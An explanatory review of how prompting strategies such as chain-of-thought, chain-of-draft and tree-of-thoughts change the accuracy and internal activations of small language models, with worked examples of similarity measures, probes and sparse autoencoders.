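# How Prompting Strategies Change the Internal Representations of Small Language Models

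## Small language models, their activations and the prompts compared

A prompting strategy is a way of wording a request to change how a language model produces its answer. The simplest strategy asks for the answer alone. Others ask for reasoning first. Chain-of-thought (CoT) asks for reasoning in full sentences, chain-of-draft (CoD) for steps of a few words, and tree-of-thoughts (ToT) for a search among alternative steps. The prompt changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text and its weights. These activations are the model's internal representation of the text, and the model computes every word of output from them. The weights, billions of numbers set during training, stay the same during use.

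Most people judge a prompting strategy by how many answers the model gets right with it. Researchers who study internal representations examine which activations change with the prompt, by how much, and whether the change is related to the better answers. Much of this work uses small models.

### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters (another word for weights). *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), on physics teaching in underdeveloped regions, notes limits of 3, 7 and 24 billion, but defines a small model as one that runs well on a device like a phone. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of reasoning prompts, calls a model small below 5 billion and medium from 5 to 15 billion.

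Here "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters. This limit is generous because much of the evidence on activations comes from models with 7 or 8 billion. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) lists the dimensions of two of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Both have 32 attention heads in each layer and hidden states 4,096 numbers wide. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

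Researchers who have a model's weights on their own machine can record any activation, repeat a run exactly, or change a value partway through and see how the answer changes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, contrast this with biological brains, which allow far less access. A model that a company offers only through an online service usually returns little besides text.

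Larger models can be open too, and Guo and colleagues ran open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The stronger reason to use small models is that they need less memory and computation. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. In *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches and colleagues, 2026), small models answered questions from retrieved documents in reasonable time on an ordinary device with no graphics card. The computation needed for each run matters because an experiment on activations may need thousands of runs, each with a change at a different layer or word.

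However, small models also fail in their own ways. When asked for a simple structured output, the models in *Less Is More* might translate the field names into another language or stop in the middle of a word. Guo and colleagues found that smaller models often don't follow instructions about how to reason, so a researcher who asks a small model for terse steps has to check that the model produced them.

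### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through each layer in turn. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it produces 36 hidden states per token, which together contain 147,456 numbers. A question of 20 tokens produces nearly 3 million numbers.

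A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in a form equivalent to this:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a is the contribution of the attention heads, and f is the contribution of the feed-forward network. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

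Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every hidden state. To update token i, the head compares the query of i with the keys of i and all earlier tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A final matrix turns that average into a vector that is added to the hidden state. In the sentence "Ann is taller than Ben", one head might carry information about "Ann" to the position of "Ben". The 32 heads of a layer do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

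The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Many recent models add a gate, which does not matter here. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons, and a neuron's activation is the value of its entry for that token. If the value is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing to the output.

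After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last token by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). It converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks the next token. The rule may always take the most probable token or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

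### Two routes from prompt to activation

Every hidden state is a fixed function of the model's weights θ, the prompt x and the text y that the model has written so far. Since θ never changes during use, a different prompting strategy can alter a hidden state only by supplying a different x or by leading the model to write a different y.

The first route operates before the model has written anything. An instruction adds tokens to the prompt, and attention heads carry information from those tokens to later ones. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the heads as reading the current position and all preceding ones, while the feed-forward network handles each position independently. Because information flows only forward, the instruction's effect depends on where it is placed. If "think step by step" comes before the question, it can change the hidden states of every token in the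 question, but if it comes after, its influence begins with its own tokens.

The second route begins with the first generated token. That token passes through all the layers and produces hidden states that the heads at every later position can use. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describe written steps as an external memory. Without them, a model has to do all its reasoning within its hidden states, and the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can fit in. Each written token adds another pass through the whole network, which can build on the result of the previous pass.

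*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced chain-of-thought prompting, tested a prompt that put the reasoning after the answer. It did about as well as a prompt with no reasoning. The architecture would lead one to expect this, because text written after an answer cannot change the hidden states that produced it. The prompt still contained worked reasoning that could affect those states directly, but it brought little improvement. This suggests that most of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting comes from the reasoning the model writes before it answers. However, the models had 137 and 540 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to small models. It also doesn't rule out that an instruction to reason *first* prepares the hidden states in some useful way.

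Comparing the hidden state just before the answer under direct prompting and under CoT mixes the two routes, because both the instruction and the text between it and the answer differ. Researchers can isolate the first route by pasting the same reasoning text after two different instructions, and the second by keeping the instruction fixed and varying the text.

### The four strategies

Direct prompting means asking a model for an answer without written reasoning. Wei and colleagues call it standard prompting and use it as their baseline. Their prompt contains a few questions with answers, called exemplars, followed by the new question. A prompt with exemplars is "few-shot", and one with only an instruction is "zero-shot".

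Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts in the same paper include reasoning between the question and the answer of each exemplar. One exemplar asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The direct version gives only the answer, 11, while the CoT version first states that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Most of the arithmetic tests used a set of eight such exemplars, written by hand. At the time, the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, but many newer small models also benefit from it.

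Kojima and Gu (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. Both versions are called chain-of-thought (CoT). Eight worked exemplars put hundreds of tokens before the question and can change all of the question's hidden states, while Kojima and Gu's phrase comes after the question and leaves those states unchanged. Two studies of CoT may therefore be measuring different changes.

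Chain-of-draft prompting keeps the reasoning steps but shortens them. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ask the model to think step by step but use at most five words for each step. IBM's *New prompting techniques tackle model bloat* reproduces the instruction to write "a minimum draft for each thinking step". Because the limit applies to each step rather than the whole answer, a hard problem can still have many steps. In one of the examples in *Chain of Draft*, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. The CoT answer takes about six sentences, while the chain-of-draft answer is a line of algebra: 20 − x = 12, so x = 8.

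Nothing enforces the five-word limit, and small models vary in how closely they follow it. On grade-school maths problems, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's average output fell from 236 tokens under CoT to 41 under CoD, a reduction of 83%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell from 141 to 75, a reduction of 47%. Any comparison of activations under the two prompts is therefore affected by how much each model shortens its output.

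Tree-of-thoughts is a procedure that runs around the model. In a CoT answer, an early mistake stays in the context and later steps build on it. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, let the model consider several ways forward and give up the bad ones. They call each intermediate step a thought, which may be a line of arithmetic or a whole paragraph, and they work in three stages:

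- Proposal. Given the question and the steps so far, the model produces several candidate next steps, either as one list or in separate samples.
- Evaluation. The model rates each partial solution, or votes among them. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about reaching 24 from four numbers, the ratings were "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".
- Search. An ordinary program decides where to go on. Breadth-first search keeps the best few candidates at each level and extends them all. Depth-first search follows one promising line until it succeeds or looks hopeless, then backs up and tries another.

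Tree of Thoughts can take 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as CoT. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes a search agent outside the model that holds the tree and makes all the choices. The model is a stateless component that the agent calls when it needs a proposal or a rating. Each call starts from a fresh prompt, so the hidden states computed while rating a candidate are gone by the next call. Only the text that the agent passes on is kept, and when one branch replaces another, its context contains nothing from the rejected branch.

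Many prompts called tree-of-thought (ToT) work differently from the search of Yao and colleagues. *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning* (Hulbert, 2023) notes that the published methods need many model calls and offers a single prompt instead. The prompt asks the model to imagine three experts who each write down a step, share it, and leave if they find they are wrong. The model writes one continuous text without an outside program. Nothing is really pruned, because the abandoned branches stay in the context and attention heads can still read them. In terms of activations, this is chain-of-thought in an unusual format. Guo and colleagues also ran their ToT prompt in a single pass, so their ToT results apply to an imagined tree rather than to Yao and colleagues' search.

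### One question under four prompts

The examples below use the question "Ann is taller than Ben, Ben than Cal, Cal than Dee. Is Ann taller than Dee?", which is about 20 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The outputs illustrate what a small model might write, and real answers are often longer. ToT appears twice, once as a search and once as a single prompt.

| Strategy | Instruction added to the question | Plausible output | Tokens written |
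|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer only yes or no. | Yes. | 2 |
| CoT | Think step by step, then answer yes or no. | Ann is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Cal, so Ann is taller than Cal. Cal is taller than Dee, so Ann is taller than Dee. The answer is yes. | about 37 |
| CoD | Think step by step, five words at most per step, then answer yes or no. | Ann > Cal; Cal > Dee; Ann > Dee. Yes. | about 14 |
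| ToT, search | Separate requests to propose three next deductions, to rate each one, and to answer. | Proposals such as "Ann is taller than Cal"; ratings such as "sure"; finally "Yes." | about 55, over nine calls |
| ToT, single prompt | Imagine three branches of reasoning, compare them, then answer yes or no. | Branch 1: Ann is taller than Cal, and Cal than Dee, so yes. Branch 2: Ben is taller than Dee, and Ann than Ben, so yes. Branch 3: Dee comes last, so yes. All three agree: yes. | about 50 |

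Under direct prompting, the model has to connect Ann to Dee before it writes anything. It can spread this work over the tokens of the prompt. For example, the hidden state at "Cal" may already encode that Cal is shorter than Ann. But the model doesn't write out any intermediate conclusions.

With CoT, about 35 tokens come before the word "yes", and each has its own hidden state in every layer. Once the model has written "Ann is taller than Cal", an attention head at a later position can use that conclusion directly, leaving only the link to Dee. The CoD draft states the same conclusion in three tokens, with a symbol in place of "is taller than". If the CoT and CoD activations differ at the answer, the cause could therefore be the length of the text, the symbols, or how the model combines the facts.

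In the first call of the search, the program requests three deductions, and the model generates "Ann is taller than Cal", "Ben is taller than Dee" and "Cal is taller than Ann". In three more calls, the model rates them "sure", "sure" and "impossible". The program keeps the first deduction and sends it back with the question. A second round of four calls produces "Ann is taller than Dee", and the program requests the answer in a ninth call. The model writes only about 55 tokens across the nine calls but reads about 400, because each call repeats the question. If each rating included a sentence of reasoning, the number of tokens written would roughly triple. The search produces nine sequences of hidden states, whereas the single prompt produces one, so a researcher has to decide which call to examine before comparing the search with CoT.

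The correct answer is "yes" in every row, so a model could also answer correctly by favouring whichever name comes first. Asking "Is Dee taller than Ann?" about the same four people would check for this, because a model using that shortcut would wrongly say yes again.

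## What the prompting strategies do to accuracy in small models

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting often makes models of 7 to 8 billion parameters much more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared CoT with direct prompting on 25 tasks. Mean accuracy rose from 46% to 69% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% on Qwen 2.5 7B with CoT, but on some tasks CoT did worse than direct prompting. If a change in activations explains why CoT works, it should be absent, or at least different, on those tasks.

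### Full sentences and short drafts

Xu and colleagues compared direct prompting, CoT and CoD on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Direct | CoT | CoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.7 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| Zoom SLM 2.3B | 5.9 | 77.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.2 | 59.1 | 43.1 |
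| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9 | 70.7 | 52.5 |

CoD scored 8 to 27 points below CoT but far above direct answering, keeping 63% to 73% of CoT's improvement in each model. The amount of text a model cut did not predict how much accuracy it lost. Qwen2.5-3B shortened its output by 83% and lost 16 points, while Zoom's model shortened its output by 57% and lost 27.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained no drafts of this kind, and they expect fine-tuning on them to help. If they are right, a small model's activations under CoD partly reflect an unfamiliar writing style, and a researcher could mistake that for an effect of brevity.

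### Five reasoning styles on fifteen models

StyleBench, by Guo and colleagues, covers more styles and model sizes. Besides CoT, CoD and ToT, it includes sketch-of-thought, which compresses the reasoning into symbols, and algorithm-of-thought, which tries out paths, backtracks and checks the result. Of its fifteen models, six have 270 million to 3.8 billion parameters and four have 7 to 9 billion. The tasks are GSM8K, competition maths (AIME), the Game of 24, logic questions (LogiQA) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). StyleBench has no direct-answer condition, so its results can be used to rank the styles but not to tell whether any of them beats answering directly.

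The two search styles, ToT and algorithm-of-thought, beat simpler styles mainly on AIME and the Game of 24, and only in models above 15 billion parameters. CoT had the highest average on GSM8K in every size group, and sketch-of-thought was best on LogiQA. The gap between styles depends heavily on the task. With Qwen-7B, all five styles scored between 90% and 93% on GSM8K, but on LogiQA sketch-of-thought scored 51.8%, CoD 47.8%, CoT 40.0%, ToT 32.8% and algorithm-of-thought 29.4%.

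CoD had the highest average accuracy of the five strategies on Qwen-7B, at 54.0% against 50.2% for CoT. But its prompt differed from Xu and colleagues' original. It asked for a draft followed by a refined solution, set no word limit, and included 23 worked examples. The CoT prompt had no examples, and that difference alone could account for the four-point gap. The ToT scores also come from a modified method, which used a single prompt instead of Yao and colleagues' search.

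Guo and colleagues found that small models did not consistently write more than large ones on hard problems, and often settled early on an answer that could not be right. In one problem, someone adds up the page numbers of a book, counts one page twice and gets 1,986, and the model has to find that page. A 3-billion-parameter model tried a book of 60 pages, got a remainder of 156, and gave 156 as the page. The correct answer is page 33 of a 62-page book. Llama-3-8B had to make 24 from 3, 3, 12 and 12, and answered 12 + 12, which leaves out both 3s. Other replies never reached an answer. With the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10, Qwen-7B got stuck in a loop under all five styles.

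The scoring probably caused some of the reported failures. For small and medium models, the best average on CommonsenseQA was just above 6%, well below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Guo and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Yet they report 73% to 81% on the same task for Qwen-7B, one of the four medium models, which would put the group's average above 18% even if the other three scored zero. The prompts asked for a "final numerical answer" in a box when the correct answer was a letter, so the scorer may have rejected many correct replies.

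In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) scored answers to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, with and without requiring a specific answer format. Average accuracy under chain-of-thought prompting was about 25 points higher when they also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. An internal measure that tracks accuracy under a strict scorer may therefore be tracking whether the model used the required format.

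### One instruction with opposite effects

The effect of CoT can also depend on how a model was trained. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) studied code-writing models, each in two versions: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests. The CoT condition added one comment line above the problem, telling the model to think step by step before implementing. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval's 164 Python problems that each model solved at the first attempt.

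| Model | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 |

The same prompt line raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model by 13.4 points and lowered that of its instruction-tuned version by 15.2. The drop disappeared at 7 billion parameters. The differences for DeepSeek are small enough to be due to chance. On two other sets of coding problems, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models changed in the same directions, but only by about 3 to 4 points.

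Part of the loss came from a limit of 512 tokens per reply. Under CoT, the tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 339 tokens on average instead of 227. The share of replies that hit the limit before the code was complete rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of those replies failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that this explains about a third of the loss. The rest came from worse code, since the success rate among complete replies also fell, from 66.7% to 52.3%.

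The base model, by contrast, wrote less under CoT, 253 tokens instead of 317. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that it treats the line as ordinary documentation, which helps it get to a complete program sooner. Their results for other comment lines support this. On the half of HumanEval that they held out for testing, a comment asking for type hints raised the base model's accuracy from 4.9% to 22.0%, compared with 15.9% for the CoT line. For the tuned model, the CoT line gave the worst result of twelve styles, at 34.1%, while a line asking it to plan the solution before coding gave 48.8%, about the same as no comment. With only 82 problems in that half, small differences mean little. Still, neither model's result can be described simply as the effect of reasoning.

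Ghoshal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the hidden states, to tell the CoT prompt from the direct one. In all four models of 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, the probes succeeded within the first few layers. They worked equally well whether CoT improved accuracy, reduced it or made no difference. Researchers studying activations therefore can't tell from a clear internal difference between two prompts which one will give better answers.

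### Is there a minimum size for reasoning?

In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) gave CoT prompts to 23 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that reasoning improves sharply above about 1.6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 XL (1.54 billion) scored 19.6%, about the level of guessing, and Stable LM 2 (1.64 billion) scored 43.0%. Models from the OpenELM family did not fit this pattern.

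Another test used deduction problems with invented words, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. In one problem, sterpuses are transparent and Wren is a sterpus, and the model must prove that Wren is transparent. The test had 100 problems for each of six logical rules, and a program compared each proof with the correct one. On proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL scored 0% and an instruction-tuned Stable LM 2 scored 22%.

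This is weak evidence for a threshold in size. The models on either side of it differ by only 7% in parameter count, but they are five years apart in age and were trained on different data. The GPT-2 models were also given three worked examples instead of eight, because longer prompts did not fit. Smaller models from other families often did better than GPT-2. OpenELM-270M-Instruct scored 11% on proof by contradiction. On proof by cases, OpenELM-270M scored 41%, while GPT-2 Large, nearly three times its size, scored 0%. On the simple rule in the Wren example, a model with 135 million parameters scored 68%.

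Training can move the threshold too. After Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned OpenELM-270M on worked proofs, its score on proof by contradiction rose from 3% to 46%, without any examples in the prompt. The gains were uneven, and SmolLM2-135M's score on proof by cases fell from 19% to 0%.

A limit of 1.6 billion parameters doesn't hold for newer small models. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning problems designed so that models cannot have seen them in training, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 28.2%, higher than two models with 1 billion parameters, a Gemma model (13.6%) and a Llama 3.2 model (7.7%). In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and Liu (2025) trained reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters that clearly beat earlier models trained on fully open data. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that comes close to leading large systems on competition maths, and concludes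 that reasoning ability doesn't grow in simple proportion to size.

Some tasks do show a size threshold, but it varies by task. *ProtStructQA* (2026) finds one between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for Qwen3 models that turn questions about protein structure into executable queries. Problem length also matters. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the accuracy of eight frontier models fell toward chance once a proof needed more than ten steps, even when the steps formed a simple chain, and the models increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved. A transitivity result such as "this model can order people by height" should therefore include the number of people.

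### What counts as a direct answer

A gain from CoT is the difference between accuracy with CoT and accuracy with direct answers, and the latter is not straightforward to measure. Ariel and colleagues distinguish two ways to get a direct answer. For a *requested* answer, the researcher tells the model to give only the final answer. For a *forced* answer, the researcher writes the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and allows at most 16 more tokens. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they checked, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

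They ran both versions, and CoT, on 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters. Going by their names, eleven of these have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but only one has fewer than 3 billion. For each model they calculated *w*, the share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens. On average, *w* was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition maths), and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. With a stricter instruction not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of the GSM8K answers were still longer than 16 tokens.

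A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers contained a real reasoning step, and checked its judgments against human raters. The model found a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. The other long answers mostly restated the question or added similar filler. Almost none of the short answers contained a reasoning step.

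The extra text pays off. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time. Forced answers to the same questions were correct 17.7% of the time, and CoT answers 46.9%. If long requested answers score like CoT answers and short ones like forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

where C is accuracy with CoT and F is accuracy with forced answers. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model far above the small range, shows how much this can matter. Even with its reasoning mode off, it gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. CoT improved on its forced answers by 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over its requested answers. The measured gain was 2.7.

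Since *w* differs so much between models, the choice of baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. In about one in five pairs of models, switching from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more. On MATH-500, the old claim that CoT helps larger models more held in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with forced ones. The claim that CoT hurts the smallest models rarely held under either baseline, so the small Qwen coder's 15-point loss looks like an exception.

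Forcing a bare answer by starting the model's reply can itself change accuracy. One 35-billion-parameter Qwen model almost never wrote out its working when asked for a bare answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers started its reply with the opening of the answer box. That opening is extra text, and it can change what the model does next.

### Comparing activations with and without chain-of-thought

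The same problem affects any study that compares activations under CoT with activations under "no CoT". Suppose a researcher asks Llama-3.1-8B for bare answers to GSM8K and records the hidden state just before each answer. Ariel and colleagues found that 27% of this model's answers to GSM8K were long when it was asked for only the answer. Most long answers put the text before the answer, so many of the supposedly direct hidden states would follow written reasoning. If those states resemble CoT states, the average difference between the two conditions shrinks by the same factor as the gain in accuracy, 1 − w. Measures of how much the states vary could increase, because the direct group mixes two kinds of state.

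Dropping the long replies doesn't solve this, because models tend to write more on harder questions. The remaining replies would come from easier questions, and a difference in difficulty would look like a difference in prompting. Similarly, CoT may seem to change one model's activations more than another's only because the second model was already reasoning in its direct answers.

Comparing hidden states at the last token of the prompt avoids the problem, but it can show only the effect of the instruction. To study the effect of written reasoning, a researcher has to make the model answer directly in one condition and begin the answer with the same words in both. For the question about Ann and Dee, the researcher would put "The answer is" at the start of the direct reply and after the CoT reasoning, then compare the hidden states at "is".

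## How activations are recorded, compared and altered

If both answers start with "The answer is", a researcher can compare hidden states at the same point in each. The researcher still has to choose a layer, reduce thousands of numbers to a few, and rule out simpler explanations for any difference.

The methods also support different kinds of claim. A similarity score can show that activations differ between two prompts. A probe can show that the activations contain enough information to predict, for example, which prompt the model received. To show that activations affect the answer, a researcher has to change them and let the model finish its computation.

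### From two prompts to two sets of numbers

The procedure starts with one question and two prompts that differ as little as possible. To compare CoT with direct prompting, Mehrafarin and Konstas changed only the system instruction, which comes before the user's message. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, made a less controlled comparison on Pythia models of 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Their CoT prompt contained three solved problems before the question, while the other prompt contained only the question. Any difference in activations could therefore come from the extra numbers and words as well as from reasoning.

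Researchers also choose which layer to record. Chen and colleagues recorded layer 2, near the start of the network, while Mehrafarin and Konstas used layers 27, 29 and 31 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Results from such different depths are hard to compare. Trying every layer and reporting the best one also makes a false positive more likely. If 32 layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 81%. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) avoided this by deciding before the analysis to use a layer three quarters of the way through each model. They also checked two other depths and got nearly the same results.

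The researcher also has to decide which tokens to compare. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) ran 100 questions under 20 system instructions and compared the hidden states of the question tokens. Each question's tokens are the same under every instruction, so they match one to one. This method works only for instructions that come before the question, and it leaves out everything the model writes.

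Written answers rarely match in length. One solution is pooling, which combines the states of all tokens into one vector, usually by taking the mean or maximum of each entry. Another is to align the answers by reasoning step. *HSRM* (2026), a method for scoring candidate solutions, keeps only the hidden states just before the breaks between steps. In the example about Ann and Dee, a researcher could similarly compare the state after "so Ann is taller than Cal" in the CoT answer with the state after "Ann > Cal" in the draft.

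### Measures of similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The dot product x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. For x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) still gives 0.96.

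A high cosine similarity needs a baseline, because hidden states from the same layer tend to point in similar directions anyway. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged selected CoT states for each question on Llama 3.1 8B, the averages for two questions from the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.83. A score of 0.83 between two prompts would therefore be weak evidence that the model processes them alike.

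Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of hidden states. X holds the states under one prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each entry, and Y holds the states of the same tokens under the other prompt. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a matrix. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when tokens that lie close together under one prompt also lie close together under the other. Suppose three tokens have one number each, and X = (−1, 0, 1). If Y = (−2, 0, 2), CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1, because only the scale has changed. If Y = (−1, 1, 0), CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25.

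Rotating all the vectors together leaves CKA unchanged too. For example, two tokens might have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) under one prompt, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) under the other. Each vector has turned by 90 degrees, so each token's cosine similarity between the prompts is 0, but CKA is 1. In Usama and Chang's data, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.03. A CKA of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way under both prompts, because the later layers have fixed weights and would process a rotated state differently.

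### Measures of activity and spread

The active-neuron count is the number of entries whose size exceeds a small threshold ε. Sparsity is the share of entries that don't:

sparsity = 1 − (active entries) / (T × d)

T is the number of tokens and d the number of entries per token. Suppose two tokens have activations (0.9, 0.02, 0, −0.4) and (0.05, 0, 1.2, 0.01). With ε = 0.1, three of the eight entries are active and sparsity is 0.625. With ε = 0.03, four are active and sparsity is 0.5. If a prompt made every activation five times smaller and ε stayed at 0.1, only two entries would count as active and sparsity would rise to 0.75, although the entries' relative sizes had not changed.

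Chen and colleagues apply this formula to hidden states. The formula is easier to interpret for the neurons of a feed-forward network, because a neuron near zero adds almost nothing to the output, whereas a hidden state can carry information in a combination of many small entries.

Effective dimension describes how many directions the hidden states spread out in. The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of the states, which records how their entries vary together. Its eigenvalues λ give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions. A common definition of effective dimension is the participation ratio:

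PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

For the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and its square is 36. The sum of the squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the participation ratio is 36 / 18 = 2. The states vary in three directions, but so unevenly that their effective dimensionality is 2. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 would give 36 / 12 = 3, and 6, 0 and 0 would give 1. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, explains that the ratio ranges from 1 to the number of dimensions and captures differences that a count of directions would miss.

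Masoomi and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the variance. With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 and a share of 95%, that number is 3, since the first two directions account for only 83%. The two measures can give very different results. On Qwen2.5-7B with a CoT prompt, Masoomi and colleagues' measure averaged 155 for easy maths problems and 285 for hard ones, a gap of about 129, while the gap in participation ratio was about 5.

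### Probes

A linear probe predicts a label from a hidden state h. For a label with two values, such as CoT or direct, it computes the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A researcher records hidden states with known labels and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe's predictions fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions, because states from the same answer resemble each other, and a probe trained on some of them could label the rest correctly just because they came from the same question. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore kept all the states from a question in the same fifth of the data, and tested a probe on each fifth after training it on the other four.

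Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

High probe accuracy shows that the label is decodable from the hidden states, but not that the model uses the information. Usama and Chang trained probes on fourteen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the category of a system instruction, such as persona or safety, from the change the instruction caused in the hidden state. The probes averaged 98% accuracy, against 21% for guessing, and exceeded 85% in every layer, including layers where CKA stayed close to 1. A probe can detect a small change if the change is consistent. But the data contained only 19 different instructions, so the probes may have learned to recognise each instruction instead of its category.

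### Sparse autoencoders

One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. The encoder turns the hidden state x into a longer list of feature values h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from h. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_k|)

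In this formula, the constant λ sets how heavily active features are penalized. Chen and colleagues used four or eight times as many features as hidden-state entries. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, whose hidden states have 2,560 entries, that makes 10,240 or 20,480 features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of the two prompts. This makes the features hard to match, because feature 17 in one SAE has no fixed relation to feature 17 in the other. Training a single SAE on both sets of states avoids this problem.

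To find "reasoning features", many researchers choose the features that are much more active on CoT text than on other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method can instead select features that respond to words typical of CoT text. A word such as "wait" may appear in many reasoning texts and produce one large, stable component in the hidden states. The reasoning varies from text to text, so its effect on the hidden states is spread over many small components.

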